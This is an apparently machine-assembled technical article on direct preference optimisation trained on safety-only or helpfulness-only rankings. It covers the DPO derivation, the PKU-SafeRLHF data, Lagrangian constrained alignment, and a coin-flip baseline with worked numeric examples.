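# Direct preference optimisation for safety alone or helpfulness alone: the trade-off it shows and its use as a baseline

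## How DPO works and what a single-objective model is

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. What the model learns depends on what the annotators meant by "better". In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of two answers to the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Answer A declines and points out the legal risks. Answer B follows the instruction and is more complete and better organised. Annotators rank B higher if they consider only helpfulness, and A higher if they consider only safety.

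Suppose a developer has tens of thousands of such pairs, each with both rankings. DPO on the helpfulness rankings produces a helpfulness-only model, which papers abbreviate to DPO-H or DPO-Helpful. DPO on the safety rankings produces a safety-only model (DPO-S or DPO-Harmless). Few developers would want to release either, but researchers studying constrained alignment use them to show what happens when training ignores one of the two aims. Constrained alignment tries to make a model as helpful as possible while meeting a set level of safety.

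### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (for "win") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (for "lose"). Learning from such pairs takes an assumption about how annotators choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

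$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%.

The older route from pairs to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it maximises

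$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model from which training starts. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Without the KL penalty, the language model can move towards text that the reward model scores inaccurately, or end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

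DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each answer keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute, and the formula is therefore of little direct use. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward instead:

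$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains expresses the annotators' choices through the language model and the reference model alone. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and write $s_\theta$ for the part of the reward that survives:

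$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss for a single preference pair:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs in the dataset. The quantity $s_\theta$ acts as an implicit reward, which is positive for answers that have become more likely since training began and negative for those that have become less likely. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with larger updates for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

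The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the strength of the KL penalty, which is implicit in DPO through the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms in the loss. If annotators prefer one answer to another three times out of four, or at odds of 3 to 1, then at the optimum the model's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the other are the reference odds multiplied by $3^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 3 when β = 1, 9 when β = 0.5, and 59,049 when β = 0.1, so a low β turns a moderate preference into near-certainty.

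That calculation assumes many judgements of each pair, but datasets usually hold only one. With a single judgement, the loss keeps falling as long as the gap between the two answers widens. How far a model moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps as well as on β, and two papers that report the same β may have trained their models to quite different distances from the reference.

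In the DPO derivation, adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. This matters for safety constraints because preference pairs can therefore show that one answer is safer than another, but not the threshold at which an answer counts as safe.

### PKU-SafeRLHF: two rankings of the same pairs

Helpfulness and safety enter DPO through the dataset, since the loss refers to neither. The dataset most commonly used for this purpose is PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University. Its method comes from a sibling project, *BeaverTails* (2023), whose annotators ranked the same answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues adopted that scheme for Safe RLHF, citing better agreement among crowdworkers. The workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, compared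 with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when asked about each separately.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the full dataset, which has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs. Annotators, with suggestions from GPT-4, first label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 19 categories of harm. Annotators then compare two answers to the same prompt, judging separately which is more helpful and which is safer.

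Most of the prompts are requests that a developer would want a model to refuse. Language models wrote more than three-quarters of them, under instructions to break at least one safety guideline. "Helpful" has an unusual meaning here because the annotation guide applies the same standards to harmful requests, ranking accuracy first, then relevant information, concision and following the instruction. One worked example compares two sets of instructions for stealing corporate secrets and marks the shorter one as more helpful. But helpfulness is more than compliance. In another example, both answers refuse to explain how to hurt people with sulfuric acid, and the refusal that adds safety advice is preferred to the curt one.

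The two rankings may agree or conflict. They agree in one example from Ji and colleagues, where a user asks for ways to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer. Annotators ranked the warning as both more helpful and safer. The rankings conflict in another example, where a user asks how to break into a government database. Both answers comply and are labelled "unsafe", but annotators ranked one as more helpful and the other as safer.

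The safety ranking picks out the safer of two answers, which may still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The preferred answer was unsafe in 82.2% of them, and only 16.0% combined a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one. These figures rest on one model's judgement, and a different judge might be more lenient. Whatever the exact share, the DPO loss uses only the order of the two answers, not their safe/unsafe labels, so many steps of safety-only training can make one harmful answer more likely relative to a worse one.

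The more often the two rankings conflict, the more the two single-objective models can differ. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, report a conflict rate of 53.83% for BeaverTails, from which they took a subset of 10,000 entries for training. Two unrelated rankings would conflict on half the pairs, so this figure suggests near-independence more than opposition. The *BeaverTails* paper likewise reports no significant correlation between helpfulness scores and the safety label.

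Measurements with scoring models point to a sharper conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) sampled answers from a model before any preference training and scored them for helpfulness and safety. On BeaverTails prompts, the two scorers ranked a pair of answers in the same order only 26.1% of the time. Part of the gap from the human figure may come from noise, since careless or doubtful labels pull agreement towards 50%, and the answers were also different. For PKU-SafeRLHF, *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found conflicts in 50–60% of the pairs its selection method picked out, but that method tends to pick conflicting pairs, so the rate in the whole dataset is probably lower. None of these figures is a count of human labels over all of PKU-SafeRLHF, but about half is a fair working figure for how often the two objectives conflict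 there.

PKU-SafeRLHF also comes in several sizes. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) describes 83,400 entries with both rankings. *BSO* (2026) follows earlier work on constrained methods in using PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Two papers that report results on "PKU-SafeRLHF" may therefore have used different pairs.

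### What the choice of ranking changes

To train a single-objective model, a developer applies the loss above to every pair, using either the safety ranking or the helpfulness ranking to assign $y_w$ and $y_l$. Both models can use the same prompts, answers, reference model and β. Their training data then differs only in the pairs where the rankings conflict, which have $y_w$ and $y_l$ swapped.

Let $z$ be the implicit reward of the more helpful answer minus that of the other. The helpfulness-only model minimises $-\log\sigma(z)$ on every pair. The safety-only model has the same loss where the safety and helpfulness rankings agree, and $-\log\sigma(-z)$ where they conflict. On a conflicting pair, the two gradients point in opposite directions, as Li and colleagues conclude. Their description of the two losses as each other's negatives is slightly loose, because only the argument of $\sigma$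 changes sign. At the start of training, when the model equals its reference and $z$ is zero, the two gradients are also equal in size.

At the start of training, the pairs on which the rankings agree therefore push both models in the same way, and the rest push them in exactly opposite directions. If about half the pairs conflict, the two models share much of their training and should not end up as opposites. Helpfulness-only training could even make a model somewhat safer than its reference, through cases like the bribery prompt, though this would have to be tested. Li and colleagues provide one piece of evidence on how conflicting pairs drive the models apart. They trained on equal-sized subsets with different shares of conflicting pairs, then blended the objectives in varying proportions. The range of scores across the blends was narrower when fewer pairs conflicted.

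Labelling each pair for both helpfulness and safety also allows other ways of choosing the training data. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* kept only safe pairs on which the two rankings agree, which left 6,226 for training. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a baseline called DPO-safe-first, which follows the helpfulness ranking if both answers are safe and the safety ranking otherwise. Single-objective models are plainer points of comparison because, unlike a rule of this kind, they don't include a decision about how to trade one aim against the other.

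### The reference model and the scorers

Much of this research starts from the same reference model, Alpaca-7b-reproduced. Dai and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B on the 52,000 instruction-following examples of the Alpaca dataset. They chose it because it was small enough to train repeatedly and gave both harmful and harmless answers, sometimes to the same prompt. Human annotators judged 53.08% of its answers on the evaluation prompts to be harmful, so its safety could improve or worsen considerably with further training.

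It also suits the DPO derivation fairly well. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the dataset's answers as the reference, and Alpaca models generated the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF. More recent work often starts from models that did not generate the answers. *BSO*, for example, starts from public versions of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

Researchers score answers with two models from the Safe RLHF project. The Beaver reward model rates helpfulness, and Dai and colleagues fitted it to the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley-Terry formula. The Beaver cost model rates harmfulness. Besides the pairwise safety comparisons, its loss has a term for the safe/unsafe labels, which works as if each answer were also compared with an imaginary answer on the border of safety, with a cost of zero. Unsafe answers should therefore score above zero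 and safe ones below. This gives the zero point a meaning that pairwise comparisons alone could not give it. *BSO* uses it to report the share of answers with a cost of zero or less.

A lower cost means a safer answer, but many papers reverse the sign so that higher is better on both scales. For example, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports a cost of −4.71 as a harmlessness score of 4.71. From here on, "safety score" means the negated cost.

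The scorers come in more than one version. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the beaver-7b-v1.0 pair, both as a training signal and for evaluation. Other papers use the "unified" pair, which Dai and colleagues trained on a balanced sample from all three rounds of their project so that they could judge successive models by the same standard. Raw scores from the two versions are not interchangeable, and both sometimes disagree with human rankings. Beaver is also the name of the language models that Safe RLHF produced. The third, Beaver-v3, gave harmful answers to 2.45% of the evaluation prompts, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca.

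### The constrained problem

Safe RLHF also introduced the problem that most of the later methods try to solve. Its first formulation maximises reward while keeping the cost of every answer to every prompt at or below zero. No one can check every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues constrained the average cost instead, with an adjustable constant to make the condition stricter or looser. A model can meet this condition and still give a few very harmful answers if many very safe ones offset them in the average.

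Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, write the problem in terms of improvement over the reference model. With $g(x,y)$ as the safety score and a single safety condition, it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] \;\ge\; b$$

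The goal is to make the model as helpful as possible without straying too far from the reference, on condition that its average safety score exceeds the reference model's by at least the safety margin $b$. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses the older form, which requires the average cost to be at or below a fixed threshold. The two forms are equivalent if the reference model's average is known. The margin has an advantage for methods that learn from preference pairs alone, because such pairs determine the safety score only up to a shift for each prompt. This shift cancels when one subtracts two averages over the same prompts, but not when one compares an average with a fixed threshold.

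The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier λ, a non-negative weight on safety. It turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the combined reward $r + \lambda g$. The difficulty is then finding the λ that just satisfies the condition. Safe RLHF adjusts λ throughout training, raising it while the average cost is too high and lowering it once the model is safe enough. Huang and colleagues instead compute λ before training from a closed-form expression.

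Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts λ during training, with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and the middle weights still fell short of Safe RLHF. Single-objective DPO models are the extremes of this comparison. With λ at zero, the constrained problem reduces to the objective that DPO solves on helpfulness pairs, so the helpfulness-only model shows the result of training without a safety constraint. Its safety score is the first thing to check in any such comparison. If that score already clears the margin $b$, the constraint is unnecessary, and a constrained method's success in meeting it is weak evidence that the method works.

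The safety-only model shows roughly how much safety a model can learn from the same pairs at the same β, and how much helpfulness it loses. This is not an upper limit on safety, because a multiplier well above 1 weighs safety more heavily than safety-only DPO does. A constrained method that reaches the same safety score but is no more helpful has gained nothing from the helpfulness rankings. Both baselines can use the same pairs, reference model and loss as a DPO-based constrained method, which makes a difference in scores easier to attribute to how that method balances safety and helpfulness.

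Some methods train one or both baselines as part of their own procedure, so these baselines require no extra training. PeCAN, the version of Huang and colleagues' method that learns from preference pairs alone, first trains a separate model on each ranking, then uses the two models to set λ and to relabel data for a third model. Du and colleagues train only the helpfulness baseline. They run standard DPO on the helpfulness pairs, then use the resulting model in place of a reward model while training on the safety rankings.

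## Theory: where the two single-objective models lie among achievable trade-offs

If a language model could represent every probability distribution over answers, the constrained problem would have an exact solution. We could then work out where the two single-objective models lie relative to the best trade-offs, and draw a line between them that a constrained method should beat.

### The constrained optimum

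With the combined score $s = r + \lambda g$ in place of the reward, the earlier formula for the best solution gives a model $\pi_s$. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) contains a short proof that no other model does better on the penalised objective. With $Z(x)$ again as the sum that rescales the probabilities, any candidate model $q$ satisfies, on any prompt,

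$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[s] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_s)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $q$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical distributions, so the objective is highest when $q = \pi_s$. Written out in full, the best model is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda\, g(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

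As λ rises from zero, this formula traces a path of models that starts at the helpfulness-only model. The safety-only model is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(g/\beta)$, and generally no finite λ produces it at the same β. This is because the formula weights helpfulness by $1/\beta$ however large λ becomes, whereas safety-only training ignores helpfulness. The two models could match only if $r + \lambda g$ and $g$ differed by a constant on each prompt, which would make helpfulness a linear function of safety.

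The exponent can also be split into $r/\beta$ and $g/(\beta/\lambda)$. At β = 0.1 and λ = 10, safety acts as strongly as it would in safety-only training with β = 0.01. A large λ therefore gives a model close to a safety-only model with a much smaller β, and the helpfulness term $r/\beta$ matters mainly when two answers are about equally safe. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) prove the equivalent result that the constrained optimum is the helpfulness-only model retrained for safety with parameter β/λ. Their own method applies this result by training a model on one objective and then on the other.

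Using a weighted average of the scores, $(1-w)r + wg$, with β fixed and $w$ running from 0 to 1, gives a different path that does join the two single-objective models. Multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the best model unchanged, so the weighted average gives the same model as $r + \lambda g$ with $\lambda = w/(1-w)$ and β raised to $\beta/(1-w)$. An even average corresponds to λ = 1 with β doubled. Varying $w$ and varying λ will therefore generally produce different curves from the same data, though both curves include the helpfulness-only model.

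The size of λ also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling every safety score and the margin would halve λ and leave the constrained optimum unchanged, but it would change the safety-only model in the same way as halving β. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the scale depends on how consistently annotators choose the safer answer. More consistent choices imply larger differences in $g$, so safety-only training moves the model further.

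### How the dual function sets λ

It remains to find the λ that meets the safety margin $b$. Write $h = g - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] - b$ for an answer's safety score relative to the required average. The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is the highest value that any model can achieve on the penalised objective plus λ times its average $h$. Huang and colleagues show that it has an explicit form:

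$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda\, h(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

A model that meets the margin has an average $h$ of at least zero, so the extra term cannot lower its value. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore at least the best value achievable under the constraint. The smallest $D(\lambda)$ over all λ ≥ 0 equals that best value if some model has an average $h$ above zero (Slater's condition).

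Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the same function to steer a frozen model while it generates text. They work with a limit on average cost. In terms of a safety margin, their derivatives read

$$D'(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] - b, \qquad D''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(g)\big] \ge 0$$

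The slope is the safety improvement at λ minus the required margin. Because the second derivative is never negative, average safety never falls as λ rises. If the slope at λ = 0 is zero or positive, the helpfulness-only model meets the margin and the right weight is zero. Otherwise, λ has to rise until the slope reaches zero, and a binary search finds that point. No λ can meet a margin beyond what any model can reach, and a margin exactly at the limit may need an infinite λ, so Chittepu and colleagues search only up to a fixed maximum.

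The resulting λ measures how much of the penalised objective the developer gives up for each further unit of required safety. Huang and colleagues can compute λ before training because every average in $D(\lambda)$ is over answers from the reference model. A developer can sample and score these answers once and reuse them for any margin.

According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a small training step on one score also raises a second score if the two have positive covariance under the current model. Helpfulness-only training therefore makes a model safer than its reference at first if the reference model's more helpful answers tend to be safer, and less safe if they tend to be less safe. The covariance can change sign during training, so safety may improve early and decline later.

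On the constrained path, average helpfulness changes with λ at a rate of $1/\beta$ times the covariance of $r$ and $g$ under $\pi_\lambda$. Where that covariance is positive, adding a little weight on safety raises both the helpfulness and safety scores. A constrained model can score higher on helpfulness than the helpfulness-only model without contradicting the theory, because the helpfulness-only model maximises helpfulness minus the KL penalty, and the helpfulness score leaves out the penalty.

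### The coin-flip line

Suppose a developer chooses between the two single-objective models at random for each answer, using the helpfulness-only model with probability $p$ and the safety-only model otherwise. Each average score is then $p$ times the first model's score plus $1-p$ times the second's, so varying $p$ from 0 to 1 gives every point on the straight line between the two models. The same holds for any two models, so the attainable pairs of average scores form a convex set. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) builds on this known property of policies that may randomise. The result also applies to win rates against a fixed comparison model, because a win rate is an average over answers.

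Nor does the coin flip take the developer further from the reference model. KL divergence is convex, which means that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\pi_1 + (1-p)\,\pi_2\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \le p\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (1-p)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If both models stay within some KL budget, every mixture of them does too. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) defines an optimal aligned model at a given KL divergence, in effect the one with the highest expected reward at that divergence. The ideal helpfulness-only model meets this definition for helpfulness, because a more helpful model at the same divergence would score higher on the penalised objective. The ideal safety-only model meets it for safety for the same reason.

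Choosing between the two models by coin flip requires no multiplier, relabelled data or third training run, so the resulting line is a natural minimum standard for constrained methods. A method that lands on or below it gains little from the extra work. At a given level of safety, the constrained optimum is guaranteed to do at least as well as the coin flip on the penalised objective, which is helpfulness minus the KL penalty. It could do slightly worse on helpfulness alone if it stays closer to the reference model, so a result just under the line does not prove that the method is bad.

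### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, which the reference model gives with equal probability, and β = 1. The answers' scores for helpfulness and safety are A = (2, −2), B = (1, 1), C = (−2, 2) and D = (−1, −1). A is helpful but dangerous, C is safe but useless, B is fairly good on both and D is bad on both. The reference model's average is (0, 0), so a model's average safety score is also its improvement over the reference.

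Helpfulness-only training multiplies the four probabilities by $e^2$, $e^1$, $e^{-2}$ and $e^{-1}$, or 7.39, 2.72, 0.14 and 0.37. Dividing each factor by their sum, 10.61, gives the new probabilities. The same calculation with $g$, $r+g$ and $r+2g$ gives the other rows of the table, except the coin flip, which is the average of the two single-objective rows.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Helpfulness | Safety | KL from reference |
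|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Helpfulness-only (λ = 0) | 69.6% | 25.6% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 1.59 | −1.15 | 0.61 |
| Safety-only | 1.3% | 25.6% | 69.6% | 3.5% | −1.15 | 1.59 | 0.61 |
| λ = 1 | 10.5% | 77.6% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| λ = 2 | 0.5% | 72.6% | 26.7% | 0.2% | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Even coin flip | 35.5% | 25.6% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

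The λ = 1 model scores more than three times as high as the coin flip on both measures because it gives answer B more often. Each single-objective model most often gives the answer that scores 2 on its own measure, and gives B only 25.6% of the time, so any mixture of the two also gives B 25.6% of the time. With λ = 1, the combined scores are 0, 2, 0 and −2, so B becomes the most likely answer.

Part of the gap arises because the λ = 1 model is further from the reference than the coin flip is. Raising β to about 2.2 lowers the model's KL divergence to 0.19, the same as the coin flip's, and it then scores (0.42, 0.42), still nearly twice the coin flip's scores. At β = 1.05, its KL divergence is 0.61, the same as the single-objective models', and it scores (0.74, 0.74).

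Under the reference model, helpfulness and safety have a covariance of −1.5, which is consistent with the drop in safety after helpfulness-only training. If the developer requires only that safety not fall, so $b = 0$, the dual function is minimised at λ ≈ 0.53 and the resulting model has helpfulness 1.13. Choosing randomly between the two single-objective models, with the helpfulness-only model used 58% of the time to keep average safety at zero, gives an average helpfulness of only 0.44.

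The example also shows that the safety-only model is off the path. At λ ≈ 3.36, the constrained model matches the safety-only model's safety score of 1.59 but has a helpfulness of −0.77, compared with −1.15 for the safety-only model. It does so by moving slightly further from the reference (0.71 against 0.61). At λ = 10, the constrained model gives C almost every time and its safety score is close to 2.00, well above what safety-only training reaches at β = 1.

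Without a KL penalty, the trade-off curve would have corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for a general class of decision problems, the curve lies on the boundary of a convex polytope whose corners are policies without randomness. With two objectives, any point on the curve can be reached by mixing at most two such policies. In the example, the curve runs straight from A to B and from B to C, so mixing neighbouring corners, such as A and B, is optimal. This is consistent with how *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) treats mixtures. The line of mixtures between A and C passes well below B, and the coin flip between the two single-objective models is mostly a mixture of A and C.

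How far a constrained method can rise above the line therefore depends on whether good compromise answers exist. If B is removed and the other three answers are equally likely, the coin flip scores (−0.05, −0.05) and the λ = 1 model scores (−0.06, −0.06). The λ = 1 model no longer has an advantage, and the coin flip's raw scores are slightly higher because it moves further from the reference.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, compared training methods on artificial problems with a known trade-off curve, where prompts $x$ and answers $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1. DPO on one objective's labels ignored the other objective. DPO on only the pairs where the labels agreed, or on labels from a weighted sum of the two scores, also missed large parts of the curve. Choosing the answer with the highest first score among those that met a minimum second score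 came close to the curve.

The two problems in that comparison differ in whether a compromise scores better than randomising between the extremes. In the first, the scores are $e^x + \sqrt{y} - y$ and $-\sin x - y^2$, which are highest at $y = 1/4$ and $y = 0$ respectively. At $x = 0$, the halfway answer $y = 1/8$ scores (1.229, −0.016), better on both counts than an even coin flip between the extremes, which scores (1.125, −0.031). In the second problem, the scores are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. At $x = 0$, the halfway answer $y = 1/2$ scores (0.25, −0.41), worse on both counts than a coin flip between $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, which scores (0.50, −0.35). A rule that picks one answer per prompt therefore falls below the line in this problem.

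### What changes in real models

The coin-flip line applies unchanged to real models, because it requires only two models and an average. The curve above the line is less certain, because its formula assumes that training can reach any distribution over answers and that $r$ and $g$ are known.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, measure the first problem with a parametrisation gap ν. For every distribution over answers, some setting of the network's parameters must come within ν of it on every prompt, both in total difference between the answer probabilities and in KL divergence from the reference. If $M$ is the largest absolute value of $r$ or $h$, the value obtained by optimising λ over real networks differs from the ideal constrained optimum by at most about $(M + \beta + M\lambda)\,\nu$.

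A small error in that value does not guarantee a small error in safety. If a developer computes λ once from the ideal formula and then trains once, as Huang and colleagues do, average safety can differ from the ideal optimum's by up to

$$\sqrt{2 L_D\,(M + \beta + M\lambda)\,\nu}$$

where $L_D$ is an upper limit on the second derivative of the dual function, and so at least as large as the variance of the safety score divided by β. Because of the square root, reducing ν to a quarter only halves the bound. Nobody knows ν for a real language model, but plausible numbers suggest that the guarantee is weak. With $M = 20$, λ = 1, β = 0.1, a variance of 25 and ν = 0.01, it allows an error of about 14 points in average safety, more than the largest margin (9 points) that Zhang and colleagues try to enforce.

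Their own method, CAID, retrains the model several times and corrects λ after each round. Its bound also grows with the square root of ν and has a larger constant, so the evidence for repeated correction comes from experiments, not these theorems.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, likewise object that one-shot methods rely on an ideal optimum that a neural network may be unable to reach. Methods such as Safe RLHF instead adjust λ during training, but the standard updates come with a guarantee only for the average over all training steps, while a developer releases the model from the last step.

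They illustrate this with one prompt and two answers. The first answer has a reward of 1 and a safety score of −0.7, and the second has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0.3. Average safety must be at least zero, which the reference model just achieves by giving the first answer 30% of the time. At λ = 1 both answers have a combined score of 0.3, so the reference model is already optimal. Standard updates kept oscillating around this solution, while a version that anticipates the next gradient converged to it. For real networks, that version is guaranteed only to get close to the optimum, and how close depends on approximation and sampling errors.

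Limited parameters can also distort the single-objective models. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of answers. In the paper's example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers. Training raises θ to put the first above the third, which also makes the second answer less likely, even though it has the highest reward.

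If β = 2 and those comparisons dominate completely, θ settles at 0.5. The best answer's share falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward from 2 to 1.88, even with unlimited, noise-free data. A network with billions of parameters is far more flexible, so the example proves only that the failure is possible. Still, a DPO-trained helpfulness-only model may not be the λ = 0 model of the formula, and its position can depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

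Sample size also affects the choice of λ. Huang and colleagues found that, with 128 answers per prompt, the estimate of λ stabilised at around 600 prompts for reasonably large margins. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the estimate was too high, especially for strict margins. This is probably because a small sample misses the rare, very safe answers that a high λ would favour, so the search underestimates how much safety each λ provides. An overly high λ makes the model more cautious and less helpful.

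Errors in $r$ and $g$ can do more damage. Huang and colleagues prove that their method's losses on the objective and on the safety condition are at most proportional to the errors in the two scores, but they leave the constants unspecified. The bounds from Wachi and colleagues, which assume that both scores are linear in known features of the text, grow exponentially with $2\Gamma/\beta$. Γ combines the uncertainty in helpfulness, λ times the uncertainty in safety, and a term for the error in λ itself. At β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 7 when Γ is 0.1 and about 22,000 when Γ is 0.5. These are worst cases, but they show why a low β is risky when preference data is scarce, because it lets the model move far from its reference and also magnifies any mistake about which answers are helpful or safe.

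## Benchmark comparisons with methods that set a safety threshold

A developer who trains with DPO on a single ranking cannot specify how safe the model should be. Changing β, the training time or the ranking will change the safety score, but the developer has to measure the new score after training. Constrained methods built on DPO add a threshold. Huang et al. and Zhang et al. require a safety margin $b$ over the reference model, and both papers plot the two single-objective models beside a series of constrained ones. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, and Du et al. limit average cost instead, and the main comparison in each of their papers includes only one single-objective model.

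### How a threshold changes the labels

MoCAN is the version of Huang and colleagues' method that relies on scoring models. It starts by sampling answers from the reference model and scoring them for helpfulness and safety with the Beaver models. From these scores it computes the λ that should deliver the required margin, by minimising the dual function. It then relabels the training pairs. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_0$ to the same prompt, it marks $y_1$ as preferred with probability

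$$\sigma\Big(\big[r(x,y_1)+\lambda g(x,y_1)\big]-\big[r(x,y_0)+\lambda g(x,y_0)\big]\Big)$$

and otherwise marks $y_0$. Ordinary DPO on the new labels produces the final model.

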